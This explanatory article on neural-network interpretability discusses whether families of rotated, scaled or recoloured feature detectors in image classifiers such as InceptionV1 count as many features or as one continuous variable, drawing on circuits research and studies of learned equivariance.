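# Families of rotated, scaled and recoloured features in neural networks: many features or one continuous variable?

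## Features, equivariance and the ways a network can encode an angle

Neural networks that classify photographs develop detectors for simple features such as edges, textures, curves and patches of colour. Many of these detectors come in groups whose members differ only by a transformation. In one group, each detector responds to the same arc, tilted a few tens of degrees from the previous one, and together they cover the full circle. Other groups repeat one detector at several sizes or in several hues. Such a group is a *feature family*, where a *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents.

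One much-studied family is in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. About ten units in one of its layers detect curves, each in its own range of orientations. One can count these as ten features, since each unit detects something different, or as a single variable, the curve's orientation, which the units encode together.

The choice affects how researchers analyse networks, because many of them try to break a network's activity down into a list of features. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a set of informal notes, Anthropic's interpretability team asked how anyone could know the right length for that list, or notice that a method had split one true feature into many parts. The team added that every definition of a feature it had considered seemed unsatisfying.

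### Units, layers and directions

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of *layers*. Each layer consists of *units* (or neurons), and each unit computes one number, its *activation*. The unit multiplies the activations of the previous layer by learned weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In InceptionV1 this function is the *ReLU*, or rectified linear unit, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU activations are therefore never negative, which restricts how a unit can represent a quantity that takes negative values, such as a cosine.

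InceptionV1 is a *convolutional* network. A convolution applies one small pattern of weights at every position of the image, so a unit that detects upward arcs detects them anywhere in the image. "Unit" here means one such pattern and the map of activations it produces; researchers also call this a "channel". The first five layers are named conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b, and the next is mixed4a. The curve detectors, of which there are about ten, are in mixed3b. InceptionV1 was trained only to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and the curve detectors emerged as a by-product without anyone designing them.

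The activations of all the units in a layer at one position in the image form an *activation vector*, a point in a space with one axis per unit. A single unit corresponds to the vector with a 1 in that unit's slot and 0 everywhere else (Bau Lab's teaching page *Geometry of Distributed Representations*). A *direction* generally mixes several units in fixed proportions. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses an example by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe in which units A and B firing together mean "green" and units D and E firing together mean "square". The direction A + B represents green in this example, although no single unit does.

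Directions are attractive candidates for features because activation vectors often add up in a meaningful way. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives an example in which the activation vector for a picture of an elephant plus the vector for a picture of a pink ball is close to the vector for a picture of both. Saying that every feature is a direction implies both that features add and scale like vectors and that each feature is one-dimensional. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) pointed out that these are separate claims. The first could be true without the second, since a feature with a range of values, such as orientation, might need a plane or a higher-dimensional space.

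### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many units in neural networks are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, so labelling each unit is often not enough to interpret a network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies small models simple enough to understand fully, and traces their polysemantic units to *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. Overlapping directions interfere when their features occur together, so superposition works only if most features are *sparse* (absent most of the time).

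In an extreme case from Olah's note, four on-off units are enough to give every coloured shape in Thorpe's example its own pattern, just as four bits can represent sixteen numbers. But most of the colours and shapes can't then be picked out by any weighted sum of the four units.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an auxiliary network that researchers use to undo superposition. They train it on the activation vectors of the network under study. For each vector x, the SAE computes a set of feature activations f₁, f₂, … and rebuilds the vector as

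x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where d₁ to dₙ are directions in a learned dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has units, but training drives nearly all the f's to zero on any one input. The few that remain form the SAE's description of that input. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied SAEs to the early layers of the network and found curve features that were missing from the family of individual units.

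The formula assumes that each dictionary entry is a single direction. If the activation vectors for a feature lie along a curve, an SAE can *tile* the curve, with a separate direction for each short stretch. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) contrasts tiling with "compact capture", in which the same small set of directions is used for the whole curve and only their coefficients change from point to point.

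*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduces the *block-sparse featurizer* (BSF), a tool built around shared sets of this kind. Its dictionary entries are small groups of directions, or blocks, and each block switches on or off as a whole. The overall size of a block's coefficients gives the strength of the feature, and their proportions give the position within the feature's range. Choosing between an SAE and a BSF therefore means guessing in advance what a single feature looks like.

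### Equivariance and invariance

Write f for the function that turns an image x into activations, and g for a transformation such as a shift or a rotation. The function f is *equivariant* if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

On the left, g acts on the image before the network processes it. On the right, the network processes the original image, and g then acts on the activations in some matching way. Equivariance means that both give the same result.

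The standard example is translation in a convolutional network. When the image shifts to the right, every activation map shifts with it, though the match is inexact in networks where some layers skip positions or pool neighbouring ones. The designers of convolutional networks deliberately built in this property by using the same weights at every position.

InceptionV1 has no such arrangement for rotation, but *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) showed that it learns something close to rotational equivariance anyway. Let f(x) be the activations of ten curve detectors at one position, and suppose that their preferred orientations are exactly 36 degrees apart. If the image is rotated by 36 degrees about that position, an arc that matched one detector now matches the next, so the same ten numbers reappear, each moved one place round a ring.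 Ten such rotations restore the original order, so g belongs to the cyclic group Z₁₀, which acts on the activations by reordering them. The ring covers 360 degrees because an arc has an inside and an outside, so unlike a straight line, it looks different after a 180-degree rotation.

The equation holds only approximately for real detectors. Olah and colleagues noted that some families have missing members and that the transformations in others don't form a group.

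*Invariance* is the special case in which the activations do not change: f(g·x) = f(x). A circle looks the same at every rotation, so a unit that detects circles is invariant to rotation. A network can build an invariant unit from an equivariant family of units. InceptionV1, for example, builds circle detectors by combining curve detectors of all orientations. A single curve detector is neither equivariant nor invariant. Its activation rises to a peak and then falls as the image turns, and a graph of its activation against the angle is called the unit's *tuning curve*.

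Copies of a detector are one way to achieve equivariance, and Olah and colleagues said explicitly that there are many others. A numerical example makes the alternatives easier to compare.

### Three codes for an orientation of 30 degrees

Suppose that a layer has to carry the orientation of a curve, and that this orientation is 30 degrees.

One unit could encode the angle as **a single number**, with an activation of 30 for a curve at 30 degrees. But orientations of 359 degrees and 1 degree differ by only 2 degrees, while their activations would differ by 358. The unit also couldn't encode the curve's strength separately from its angle. If fainter curves gave smaller activations, an activation of 15 could mean a clear curve at 15 degrees or a faint one at 30.

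Encoding the orientation as two numbers, its cosine and its sine, removes both problems. An orientation of 30° becomes (cos 30°, sin 30°) = (0.87, 0.50), a point on a circle of radius 1. As the orientation makes a full turn, the point goes once round the circle. The points for 359° and 1° are about 0.03 apart. A fainter curve can have a shorter vector that points the same way.

However, a ReLU cannot output negative values. At 210 degrees the cosine and sine are (−0.87, −0.50), and a ReLU on each number would set both to zero. A layer can avoid this by using four units to carry the positive and negative parts of the cosine and of the sine separately. These units are orientation detectors with peaks at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so the pair of coordinates has become a small family of detectors.

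**Ten detectors.** Place ten detectors at 0, 36, 72 degrees and so on up to 324. Let each respond as the cosine of twice the angular difference between the curve and its preferred orientation, as long as the difference is at most 45 degrees, and with zero beyond that. The rule comes from a toy model in the 2023 notes from Anthropic, with the model's "length scale", which sets the width of the tuning curves, at one half. A curve at 30 degrees then gives:

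- at the 0-degree detector, cos(2 × 30°) = 0.50
- at the 36-degree detector, cos(2 × 6°) = 0.98
- at the 72-degree detector, cos(2 × 42°) = 0.10
- at the other seven, zero.

Every orientation activates two or three of the ten features, so they cover the circle without gaps. The coarse spacing doesn't reduce precision, at least without noise. For a curve of full strength, a response of 0.50 from the feature tuned to 0 degrees means the curve is 30 degrees to one side or the other, and the response of the feature tuned to 36 degrees shows which side.

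| Orientation | Single number | (cos, sin) | Detectors above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 359° | 359 | (1.00, −0.02) | 324°: 0.34, 0°: 1.00, 36°: 0.28 |
| 1° | 1 | (1.00, 0.02) | 324°: 0.28, 0°: 1.00, 36°: 0.34 |
| 30° | 30 | (0.87, 0.50) | 0°: 0.50, 36°: 0.98, 72°: 0.10 |
| 66° | 66 | (0.41, 0.91) | 36°: 0.50, 72°: 0.98, 108°: 0.10 |
| 210° | 210 | (−0.87, −0.50) | 180°: 0.50, 216°: 0.98, 252°: 0.10 |

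The rows for 30 and 66 degrees illustrate equivariance. Turning the image by 36 degrees shifts the three detector responses along by one place without changing their sizes. The same turn rotates the cosine-sine pair by 36 degrees, so each new entry is a mixture of both old ones. The pair is therefore equivariant too, even though its units are not reordered. Equivariance to rotation alone does not show whether a layer holds many features or one variable.

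The two codes respond differently to a turn of 10 degrees. The pair rotates by 10 degrees, as before, but the three detector responses become 0.17, 0.99 and 0.44, which are not a reordering of the old values. Between the 36-degree steps, activity shifts gradually from one detector to its neighbour.

Because of this sliding, the ten numbers, like the two, trace a closed loop as the orientation goes through a full turn. The loop is a *feature manifold*, the curved, low-dimensional set of activation vectors that a continuous variable produces. The pair's loop is a flat circle, while the ten-detector loop bends through more dimensions. A sum of *harmonics*, components that repeat a whole number of times per turn, describes this bending exactly.

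The codes also differ when two curves meet at one position. Suppose the curves lie at 30 and 210 degrees and their contributions add. The two cosine-sine pairs cancel to (0, 0), which is also the code for no curve. In the ten-detector code, a separate group of detectors is active for each curve.

### Variable coding and value coding

Neuroscientists and early neural-network researchers had names for this contrast well before anyone found curve detectors in InceptionV1. In *variable coding*, a unit stands for a variable and its activity level gives the value. In *value coding*, each unit stands for one value or a small range of values, and which units are active gives the value. The single number in the example is pure variable coding, while the ten detectors are closer to value coding. Anthropic's 2023 notes suggest this analogy, citing Thorpe (1989) for the two terms, and compare the curve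 detectors with the same alternatives of one angle unit or a sine and cosine.

Walters (1987), in *Properties of Connectionist Variable Representations*, credits the terms "variable unit" and "value unit" to Ballard and defines them by how much information each unit must signal. If a variable can take k distinguishable values, a single variable unit must be able to signal any of them, which takes log₂ k bits. A value unit needs only one bit, on or off, but covering the variable takes k units. For orientation in one-degree steps, this means one unit with about 8.5 bits or 360 units with one bit each.

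Walters treats these as the two ends of a scale, and separately measures how much the ranges of neighbouring units overlap. In this scheme the ten-detector code is intermediate and overlapping, because each detector gives a graded response over 90 degrees. Walters puts the orientation-selective neurons of the striate cortex, the first cortical visual area in mammals, in the same class.

When each unit responds to a narrow range of values, one set of units can represent several values at once, as with the two curves above, whereas variable coding needs another copy of the unit for each additional value. Wide, overlapping ranges blur nearby values, but they also provide a measure of similarity, because two orientations that activate the same unit must be near each other. Walters also observes that coarse, overlapping units can match the resolution of a variable code.

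However, they do so only jointly. Sejnowski (1987) cautioned that the firing rate of one broadly tuned cortical neuron does not directly represent the value of a variable, but is closer to the probability that the stimulus lies in a region. Similarly, a response of 0.50 from the 0-degree detector in the example could come from a curve at 30 degrees, one at 330 degrees, or a half-strength curve at 0 degrees.

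### Three views of a feature family

On the many-features view, each curve detector represents a separate feature, and the network itself has divided the circle into parts. This view follows Olah and colleagues' description of families as transformed copies. Fel and colleagues argue for the one-variable view, on which orientation is a single continuous feature that the individual detectors represent only in fragments. A third view, which draws on Anthropic's 2024 notes, is that a continuous feature is an infinite collection of one-dimensional features, one for each point on its manifold, so both descriptions are correct.

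## Rotated, scaled and recoloured detectors in trained image networks

The most detailed observations that all three views have to fit concern the ten curve detectors in mixed3b. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that these units respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and gave seven arguments that the units detect curves. Three of the arguments rest on the network's weights. For example, curve units with hand-set weights respond much like the natural ones, as Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) showed in *Curve Circuits* across a range of radii and orientations. The other four rest on which images activate the units and how the units respond when those images are rotated.

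### What activates a curve detector

The OpenAI team did much of its testing on a single unit, number 379. It began with *feature visualisation*, in which a program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise one unit's activation. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so the method gives causal evidence that a collection of photographs can't. For the curve detectors, the result was always a curve, even when the team rewarded the program for producing images that differed from one another. That test should have exposed a unit that responded equally to curves and to something unrelated. The images also have contrasting colours on the two sides of the curve and short lines at right angles to it. The team gave several explanations for these lines without clearly favouring one.

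Feature visualisation only shows what drives a unit to its maximum, so the team also sampled ImageNet images across the full range of activations. Unit 379 activates above zero in just 11% of cases, and its positive activations follow an exponential distribution, so strong responses are rare. The strongest come from curves that resemble the feature visualisation, and weak ones come from curves that are too flat or somewhat off in orientation. Before the ReLU, straight lines and images without arcs give values near zero, as do some curves about 45 degrees from the unit's preferred orientation. The most negative values come from curves more than 45 degrees away.

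The unit therefore responds to curves within very roughly 45 degrees of its preferred orientation. Ten such 90-degree ranges add up to 900 degrees, or two and a half full circles, so a typical curve should activate two or three units. The ten-detector code in the worked example above has the same overlap.

Unit 379 could be mistaken for a clock detector, because many of the images that activate it most strongly are clocks. To test what it detects, one member of the team sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves more than 45 degrees from the unit's preferred orientation. The labels separated cleanly by activation. Weak activations still matter in total, because they are much more common than strong ones. When the team weighted each activation by its frequency, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the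 unit's average output.

That figure is lower than one might expect from a pure curve detector. The team attributed the remainder to labelling errors and noisy images, and had some evidence for this. When they traced which parts of the "unrelated" images had contributed to the activation, they found that many of the images contained faint curves the labeller had missed. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues left open the possibility of a rare second cause of firing.

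### Tuning to orientation and radius

The most direct evidence that the ten units form a family comes from rotating photographs. The team took photographs that activated one curve detector, rotated them, and recorded the responses of all ten units. Each unit's response followed a roughly bell-shaped curve centred on its preferred orientation, and as one unit's response faded, its neighbour's rose. If the units detected unrelated things that happened to contain arcs, we would not expect rotating the photographs that activated one unit to activate the next.

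The team also drew curves so that they could vary orientation and radius separately, because photographs aren't labelled with either property. Some of these simple drawings raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The units responded to a wide range of radii but only a limited range of orientations. Filling in the shape or changing its colour made little difference.

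Tighter curves activated a unit over a wider range of orientations, though, so the active region in a plot of orientation against radius was a triangle. This is because a tightly bent arc turns through more directions along its length than a shallow one. In the extreme case, a full circle contains every curve orientation and a straight line contains none. A tight curve should therefore activate more members of the family at once than a gentle one, so the family's activity depends on curvature as well as orientation.

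To test whether the units respond to any shape pointing the right way, the team drew angles made of two straight lines. A unit responded somewhat when either line matched the tangent of its preferred curve, and most when the whole angle came closest to that curve. The team then rounded the corner in stages, and the peak response increased at every stage.

In the same drawings, barely visible changes in orientation or radius could move a unit's activation by several standard deviations, which the bell-shaped curves do not show. The team described the detectors as fragile and saw the same problem in edge detectors as early as the second layer. A smooth function of orientation therefore describes only the broad outline of the family's activity.

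Curve detectors also exist in the layers on either side of mixed3b. Those in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees from their preferred orientation, but those in mixed3b do not. In mixed4a, it becomes less clear which units belong to a curve family. The photographs that activate unit 406 of that layer show the tops of cups and pans viewed at a slant, so the team preferred to regard it as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions. They conceded that this was a judgement call, since the unit also looks like a detector for upward curves with odd extra responses at two other angles.

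### A catalogue of families

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance* catalogues many families besides curves. In it, Olah and colleagues estimated that the vast majority of features in early vision vary by rotation, hue, scale or some combination of these. The estimate is based on people looking through units and grouping them. In an accompanying survey, the team covered all 1,056 units in the first five layers, but they spent only a few minutes on many of them and created some of the groups for convenience.

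| Family | What varies | Repeats after | Where in InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors | orientation | 360° | conv2d2 to mixed4a |
| High-low frequency detectors | orientation | 360° | mixed3a, larger ones in mixed4a |
| Line detectors | orientation | 180° | early layers |
| Hatch texture detectors | orientation | 90° | early layers |
| Circle detectors | size | never | small in early layers, large in later ones |
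| Colour centre-surround units | hue | 360° | up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Colour-contrast units | hue and orientation | 180° in both at once | early layers |
| Snout and S-curve detectors | left or right version | two flips | middle layers |
| Dog-head detectors | snout length | never | later layers |

If a pattern has n-fold rotational symmetry, its family of rotated detectors repeats after 360/n degrees. A curve repeats after a full turn, a line after half a turn, and a hatch texture, with lines crossing at right angles, after a quarter turn. With detectors every 30 degrees, there are twelve curve detectors, six line detectors and three hatch detectors.

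Size, unlike orientation, does not return to its starting point as it increases. Scaled copies of a detector also tend to be in different layers. InceptionV1 has small circle detectors in early layers and large ones in later layers, where each unit receives input from a bigger part of the image. A feature manifold lies within a single layer, so it cannot include every member of a family spread over several layers. It is easier to argue that orientation is one variable, because a single layer such as mixed3b contains detectors for most orientations.

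Colour centre-surround units are the clearest examples of detectors that vary by hue. Each detects one hue in the middle of its receptive field and the opposite hue around it. Hue is circular, like orientation, so the family forms a ring. Some units respond to a wider range of hues than others, such as everything from yellow to red.

In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and mirrored pairs more prominent. There are detectors for dog snouts that point left and right, for S-curves and their mirror images, and for a person to the left or right of an animal. The photographs may explain this change, since their subjects are rarely upside down but a dog is about as likely to face left as right. A mirrored pair has only two members, and some pairs have no intermediate forms. For example, no rotation within the picture turns an S into its mirror image. Left-facing and right-facing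 snouts could be two values of a continuous variable, the direction of the head in three dimensions, but the S-curves seem to be two features on any of the three views.

The loosest cases are transformations only in a broad sense. Some dog-head detectors come in versions for short and long snouts, and some otherwise identical features come in human and dog versions. In a network trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, some units differ by camera perspective. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that these would not normally count as equivariance, but thought they were essentially the same phenomenon. Snout length is a continuous quantity, but it is harder to say what lies between a human and a dog.

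One experiment tested whether the families in the catalogue were real. The team trained a network roughly modelled on InceptionV1 in which half of the features came in 16 rotated copies by design and the other half were forced to be invariant to rotation. Its accuracy was very poor because nobody had tuned it, but its version of mixed3b included counterparts of the natural families of curves, object boundaries, sharp bumps and oriented fur. This supports the idea that each family has a common template. It also shows that the template does not determine the number of copies, because curve detection worked with both 16 members and about ten.

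### High-low frequency detectors

Curve detectors were easy to predict, since neuroscientists had already found similar cells in animals. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family the researchers had not expected. Fifteen units in mixed3a respond when one side of their receptive field contains a fine pattern (high spatial frequency) and the other side a coarse or smooth one (low spatial frequency). This contrast often occurs where an object in focus meets a blurred background, such as around a hummingbird's head feathers. But the units also respond where no object ends, such as where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen.

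The tests were similar to those for curves. Feature visualisations always showed a contrast between fine and coarse patterns, even when the optimisation rewarded diversity. The researchers then made artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, and varied both the angle of the boundary and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered 360 degrees. Half a turn swaps the fine and coarse sides, so this family repeats every 360 degrees rather than every 180, as a family of line detectors does.

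Fifteen units over 360 degrees average one every 24 degrees, compared with one every 36 degrees for the curve detectors. On the many-features view, orientation would consist of fifteen features in mixed3a, one for each orientation of a pattern, and ten in mixed3b, one for each orientation of a different pattern. On the one-variable view, the angle is the same kind of quantity in both cases, and only the number of samples differs.

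### Colour-contrast units and their two variables

The colour-contrast units of early vision respond to one hue on one side of a boundary and the opposite hue on the other. They vary in both hue and orientation, but the two are not independent. Take a unit that detects red on the right and cyan, red's opposite, on the left. Moving both hues half-way round the colour wheel gives cyan on the right and red on the left. Turning the original pattern by 180 degrees gives exactly the same result. Olah and colleagues write this as

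(hue + 180°, orientation) = (hue, orientation + 180°)

where the hue is that of one side and the orientation is the direction in which that side lies. Adding 180 degrees to both at once therefore changes nothing. "Red towards the right" and "cyan towards the left" are two names for one detector. Six hues and eight directions would make 48 combinations but only 24 different detectors.

Two independent circular variables would form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with hue running one way round and orientation the other. The equation merges the points of this surface in pairs. One can draw the result as a rectangle, with orientation from 0 to 360 degrees along its width and hue from 0 to 180 degrees up its height. The left edge joins the right edge, and the top joins the bottom after a sideways shift of half the width, because changing a detector's hue by 180 degrees gives the same detector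 as rotating it by 180 degrees.

Despite the shift, the result is again a torus, as a change of coordinates shows. Let

s = hue + orientation and d = hue − orientation

with both counted modulo 360 degrees. Adding 180 degrees to hue and orientation raises s by a full turn and leaves d as it was, so the two names of a detector give the same s and d. Red towards the right, with hue 0 and orientation 0, has s = 0 and d = 0. Cyan towards the left, with hue 180 and orientation 180, has s = 360, which is the same as 0, and d = 0. Red towards the left and cyan towards the right both have s = 180 and d = 180. Each detector has exactly one pair of values, and each pair of values belongs to one detector.

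The family covers a two-dimensional continuous space, but hue and orientation are not its natural coordinates, because each alone is defined only up to half a turn. One variable for the axis of the boundary and another for the pair of opposite hues would not specify which colour is on which side. The network can work without this information for some purposes. For example, line detectors in later layers receive input from colour contrasts of every hue across the line, and their responses repeat after 180 degrees.

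### How exact the copies are

The curve family's tuning curves cover the circle of orientations unevenly, leaving two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. "Double curve" units, which respond to curves in two quite different orientations, partly fill these gaps, as do the extra curve features that Gorton found with sparse autoencoders. To illustrate a circuit with four curve detectors exactly a quarter turn apart, Olah and colleagues had to select ones with even spacing and clean weights. They warned that a member of a family may be wired slightly differently from the rest or have a small exception, which someone who studied only the template would miss.

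Uneven spacing may be useful. Humans and many animals see vertical and horizontal lines more sharply than oblique ones. A common explanation, summarised by Serences and co-authors (2021), is that more neurons, with sharper tuning, cover the orientations most common in natural scenes. For a similar reason, a network trained on photographs might distribute its detectors unequally. If it does, turning the image by a fixed angle won't just shift the activity from each unit to the next, because the gaps between the units' preferred orientations and the widths of their tuning may vary.

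The ReLU also imposes a limit that training cannot remove. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) uses the known result that if a transformation acts on a layer's values as an invertible linear map both before and after the ReLU, that map can only reorder the units and multiply them by positive factors. Reordering copies of a detector meets this condition, but rotating a cosine-sine pair does not, because of the negative values. This helps explain why ReLU networks develop families of detectors.

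But a finite family can be exactly equivariant only to a finite set of angles, like the multiples of 36 degrees in the worked example. Bökman and Kahl also showed that a network can be equivariant as a whole without being equivariant layer by layer, so the argument makes families likely but not inevitable.

### Measurements of learned equivariance

Studying families one by one is slow, and researchers may choose the tidy ones. Others have measured equivariance for entire layers or networks. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) tested AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers. It misclassified 43% of upright test images, and 75% after a 90-degree rotation. They then inserted a learned linear map after one of the layers to convert the activations for a rotated image into those for an upright one, leaving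 the rest of the network unchanged. The error on rotated images fell to 44% with the map after the first layer, but only to 53% with the map after the fifth.

AlexNet's early layers are therefore close to equivariant under a quarter turn, and the later ones less so. This does not prove that the layers contain rotated copies of the same detectors, because a linear map can mix units as well as reorder them. In a related test with upside-down images, the best maps of one type used up to 25 coefficients for each output value, whereas simply reordering units would need one. Some of the mixing probably comes from positions that do not line up after the transformation. The result fits a layer with rough copies, but it also fits one that spreads orientation over many units in some other way.

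Lenc and Vedaldi also counted the units that they could treat as invariant without much loss of accuracy. For a quarter turn, these were 44% of the units in the first layer and 22% in the fifth. For a left-right flip, the share rose from 54% in the first layer to nearly 100% in the fifth. The criterion was whether the network could still classify the images, and a network may classify a dog correctly even if its left-snout and right-snout detectors have changed places. The flip result therefore does not necessarily conflict with the mirrored pairs in the middle layers of InceptionV1.

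Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, searched for the copies directly. For each unit c and rotation g, they computed

max over c′ of correlation( f(g·x)_c , g·f(x)_c′ )

The first term is unit c's activation map for the rotated image. The second is another unit's map for the original image, with the map itself then rotated. A high value means that some unit c′ in the same layer behaves like a rotated copy of c. If the best match is c itself, the unit is invariant. The study applied this measure to six trained networks and 2,000 ImageNet images, using rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

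In the early parts of all six networks, units matched rotated versions of other units better than rotated versions of themselves, and the difference shrank in later parts. So early layers tend to contain rotated copies, as the hand-made catalogue suggests. However, the measure is biased towards finding copies, because the best match among hundreds of units will be fairly good by chance alone. It also works only for multiples of 90 degrees, because at other angles the pixels of a rotated map no longer line up, so it can't check a ring of ten curve detectors at the angles that separate them.

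Bruintjes and colleagues also asked whether a network needs rotated training images to learn rotated copies of its detectors. They trained a small network on three versions of a handwritten digit task: upright digits, digits turned by multiples of 90 degrees, and turned digits whose rotation the network had to predict. They left out 0, 1, 6 and 8, which can resemble themselves or each other when turned. Up to the late layers, all three networks had about the same amount of rotational equivariance, and much more of it came from rotated copies than from invariant units. Apparently even upright digits contain enough strokes in different directions to make a family of stroke detectors useful.

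Bökman and Kahl devised a stricter test for mirrored units that covers a whole network at once. They flipped every filter of a trained network from left to right, reordered the units to match the original as closely as possible, and averaged the weights of the two networks. If every unit is symmetric or has an exact mirrored counterpart, the averaged network is as accurate as the original. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, averaging lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 2.9 or 4.4 percentage points, depending on how the network had been trained. Averaging two separately trained ResNet50s this way lowers accuracy by about 20 points.

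Four versions of ResNet50 trained without labels did worse in this test, losing roughly 6 to 12 points. This is odd, because their training explicitly rewards similar outputs for altered versions of an image, including flipped ones. Mirrored twins were most exact when Bökman and Kahl trained a network with labels and penalised it for responding differently to an image and its mirror image. The drop was then about half a point. In the first layer of a smaller network trained with this penalty, almost every filter was either symmetric or had a visible twin.

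Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, dealt with the angles that these methods leave out. They measured the effect of an infinitely small transformation. If g_t rotates an image by a small angle t, the quantity is

d/dt [ g_−t · f(g_t · x) ] at t = 0

The derivative measures how fast the result changes when we rotate the input slightly and undo the rotation at the output. It is zero for a perfectly equivariant function. A classifier outputs category scores, which have no orientation to undo, so for a complete classifier the formula measures invariance.

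The method can also trace the error to individual layers. Much of it came from *aliasing*, which occurs when a grid of pixels is too coarse to represent fine detail. On a grid with 10 samples, a wave with 7 cycles is indistinguishable from one with 3 cycles running the other way. When the image shifts, the false wave moves in the wrong direction. Nonlinear functions such as the ReLU constantly create such detail, so small errors arise even for shifts, where the design of a convolutional network should guarantee equivariance. A family of rotated detectors has these errors in addition to its own gaps.

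### Other networks and transformers

Families also appear in networks other than InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues reported finding curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. They showed curve and high-low frequency detectors from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and reported that some low-level features also form in networks trained on Places365. They called this evidence anecdotal because they had not compared networks systematically.

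The high-low frequency detectors are better documented. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* shows them in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. In each network they are individual units that together cover the full circle of orientations, but the exact orientations differ between networks. These differences fit poorly with a strict many-features view. On that view, a network with a detector at 40 degrees and a network with one at 50 degrees have different features, even though both represent the same continuous variable, orientation.

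All these networks are convolutional. Most newer image models are *vision transformers*, which cut the image into patches, exchange information between them, and use little or no convolution. Bruintjes and colleagues compared a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, another patch-based design, with four convolutional networks. Both had less rotational equivariance in their intermediate layers than the convolutional networks, but after the step near the end that averages over all positions, the transformer had the most of the six.

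Gruver and colleagues compared 410 classifiers and found that more accurate models were more equivariant to shifts, rotations and shears, whatever their architecture. Once they took accuracy into account, they found no significant difference in equivariance between architectures. A transformer that they trained further on digits at random angles misclassified 1.14% of them, compared with 0.68% for the best network with rotation built into its design.

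The two studies are compatible, because Gruver and colleagues compared the outputs of complete models, and a network can produce an invariant output in many ways. Neither study identified a specific family, such as a ring of curve detectors, inside a transformer. Low scores in the intermediate layers could mean that transformers have fewer rotated copies. They could also occur if a transformer had a complete family but each member was a direction that mixed many units, because the score compares single units.

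## The case for reading a family as many features

Studies that score single units assume that units are the right parts to score, and those who count a family as many features defend this assumption. Each of the ten curve detectors in mixed3b has its own incoming weights, so it computes its activation separately from the other nine, and its own outgoing weights, through which it affects the next layer. A researcher can visualise one detector, test it with drawings or delete it without changing the others. The network has no separate component that holds the orientation itself.

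On this view, the family's symmetry mainly saves researchers work. Olah and colleagues compare it to *inlining* in software, where a compiler copies a function's code into every place that calls it. Someone reading the compiled program sees the same instructions many times but needs to understand them only once. Likewise, a researcher who understands one curve detector has most of an explanation of the other nine. Someone still has to find the family first by looking through the units.

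Olah and colleagues describe the members as transformed copies of "the same feature", so strictly speaking they count one feature and ten copies. In the comparison with inlining, the feature corresponds to a function in the source code, and the copies correspond to that function's many copies in the compiled program. The many-features view is about the compiled program, since a trained network comes without source code and the copies are what runs.

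### Circuits between rotated families

If the members of a family are copies of one template, their weights should be copies too. Olah and colleagues checked this by examining *circuits*, groups of units and the weights that connect them. They distinguished circuits by whether the inputs, the outputs or both come in rotated versions.

The high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a have invariant inputs and equivariant outputs. Their inputs are two *factors*, each a weighted combination of units in the previous layer. One factor responds to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, and neither has a preferred orientation. The detectors get their orientation from the spatial arrangement of their positive and negative weights.

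In a simplified version, a detector receives input from two places, left and right. The fine factor has a weight of +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and the coarse factor has the opposite weights. An image that is fine on the left and coarse on the right produces 1 + 1 = 2. Its mirror image produces −2, which the ReLU sets to zero, and an image that is fine all over produces 1 − 1 = 0. The real weights cover a grid of positions, and rotating the grid pattern gives the detector for a boundary at another angle.

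Circle detectors do the reverse, turning equivariant inputs into an invariant output. A circle contains an arc of every orientation, such as an arch at the top and a bowl at the bottom. A circle detector has positive weights from each curve detector at the position where its arc would lie. Rotating the image by 36 degrees about the circle's centre shifts each curve detector's activity to the next detector, at the next position round the circle. If the weights are equal, the weighted sum stays the same, and so does the circle detector's output.

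InceptionV1 repeats this pattern at different sizes. Small curve detectors feed a small circle detector in mixed3a, and the large ones in mixed3b feed a large circle detector in mixed4a. Curve detectors also feed "evolute" units, which respond to arcs that face away from the centre.

The weights that combine colour-contrast units into a centre-surround unit form the same pattern as those of the high-low frequency detectors, but with inputs and outputs swapped, so one pattern is the transpose of the other. Sometimes the network uses the two kinds of circuit in quick succession. It first builds oriented units that detect black and white on one side and colour on the other, then combines them into units that detect a black-and-white centre with a coloured surround.

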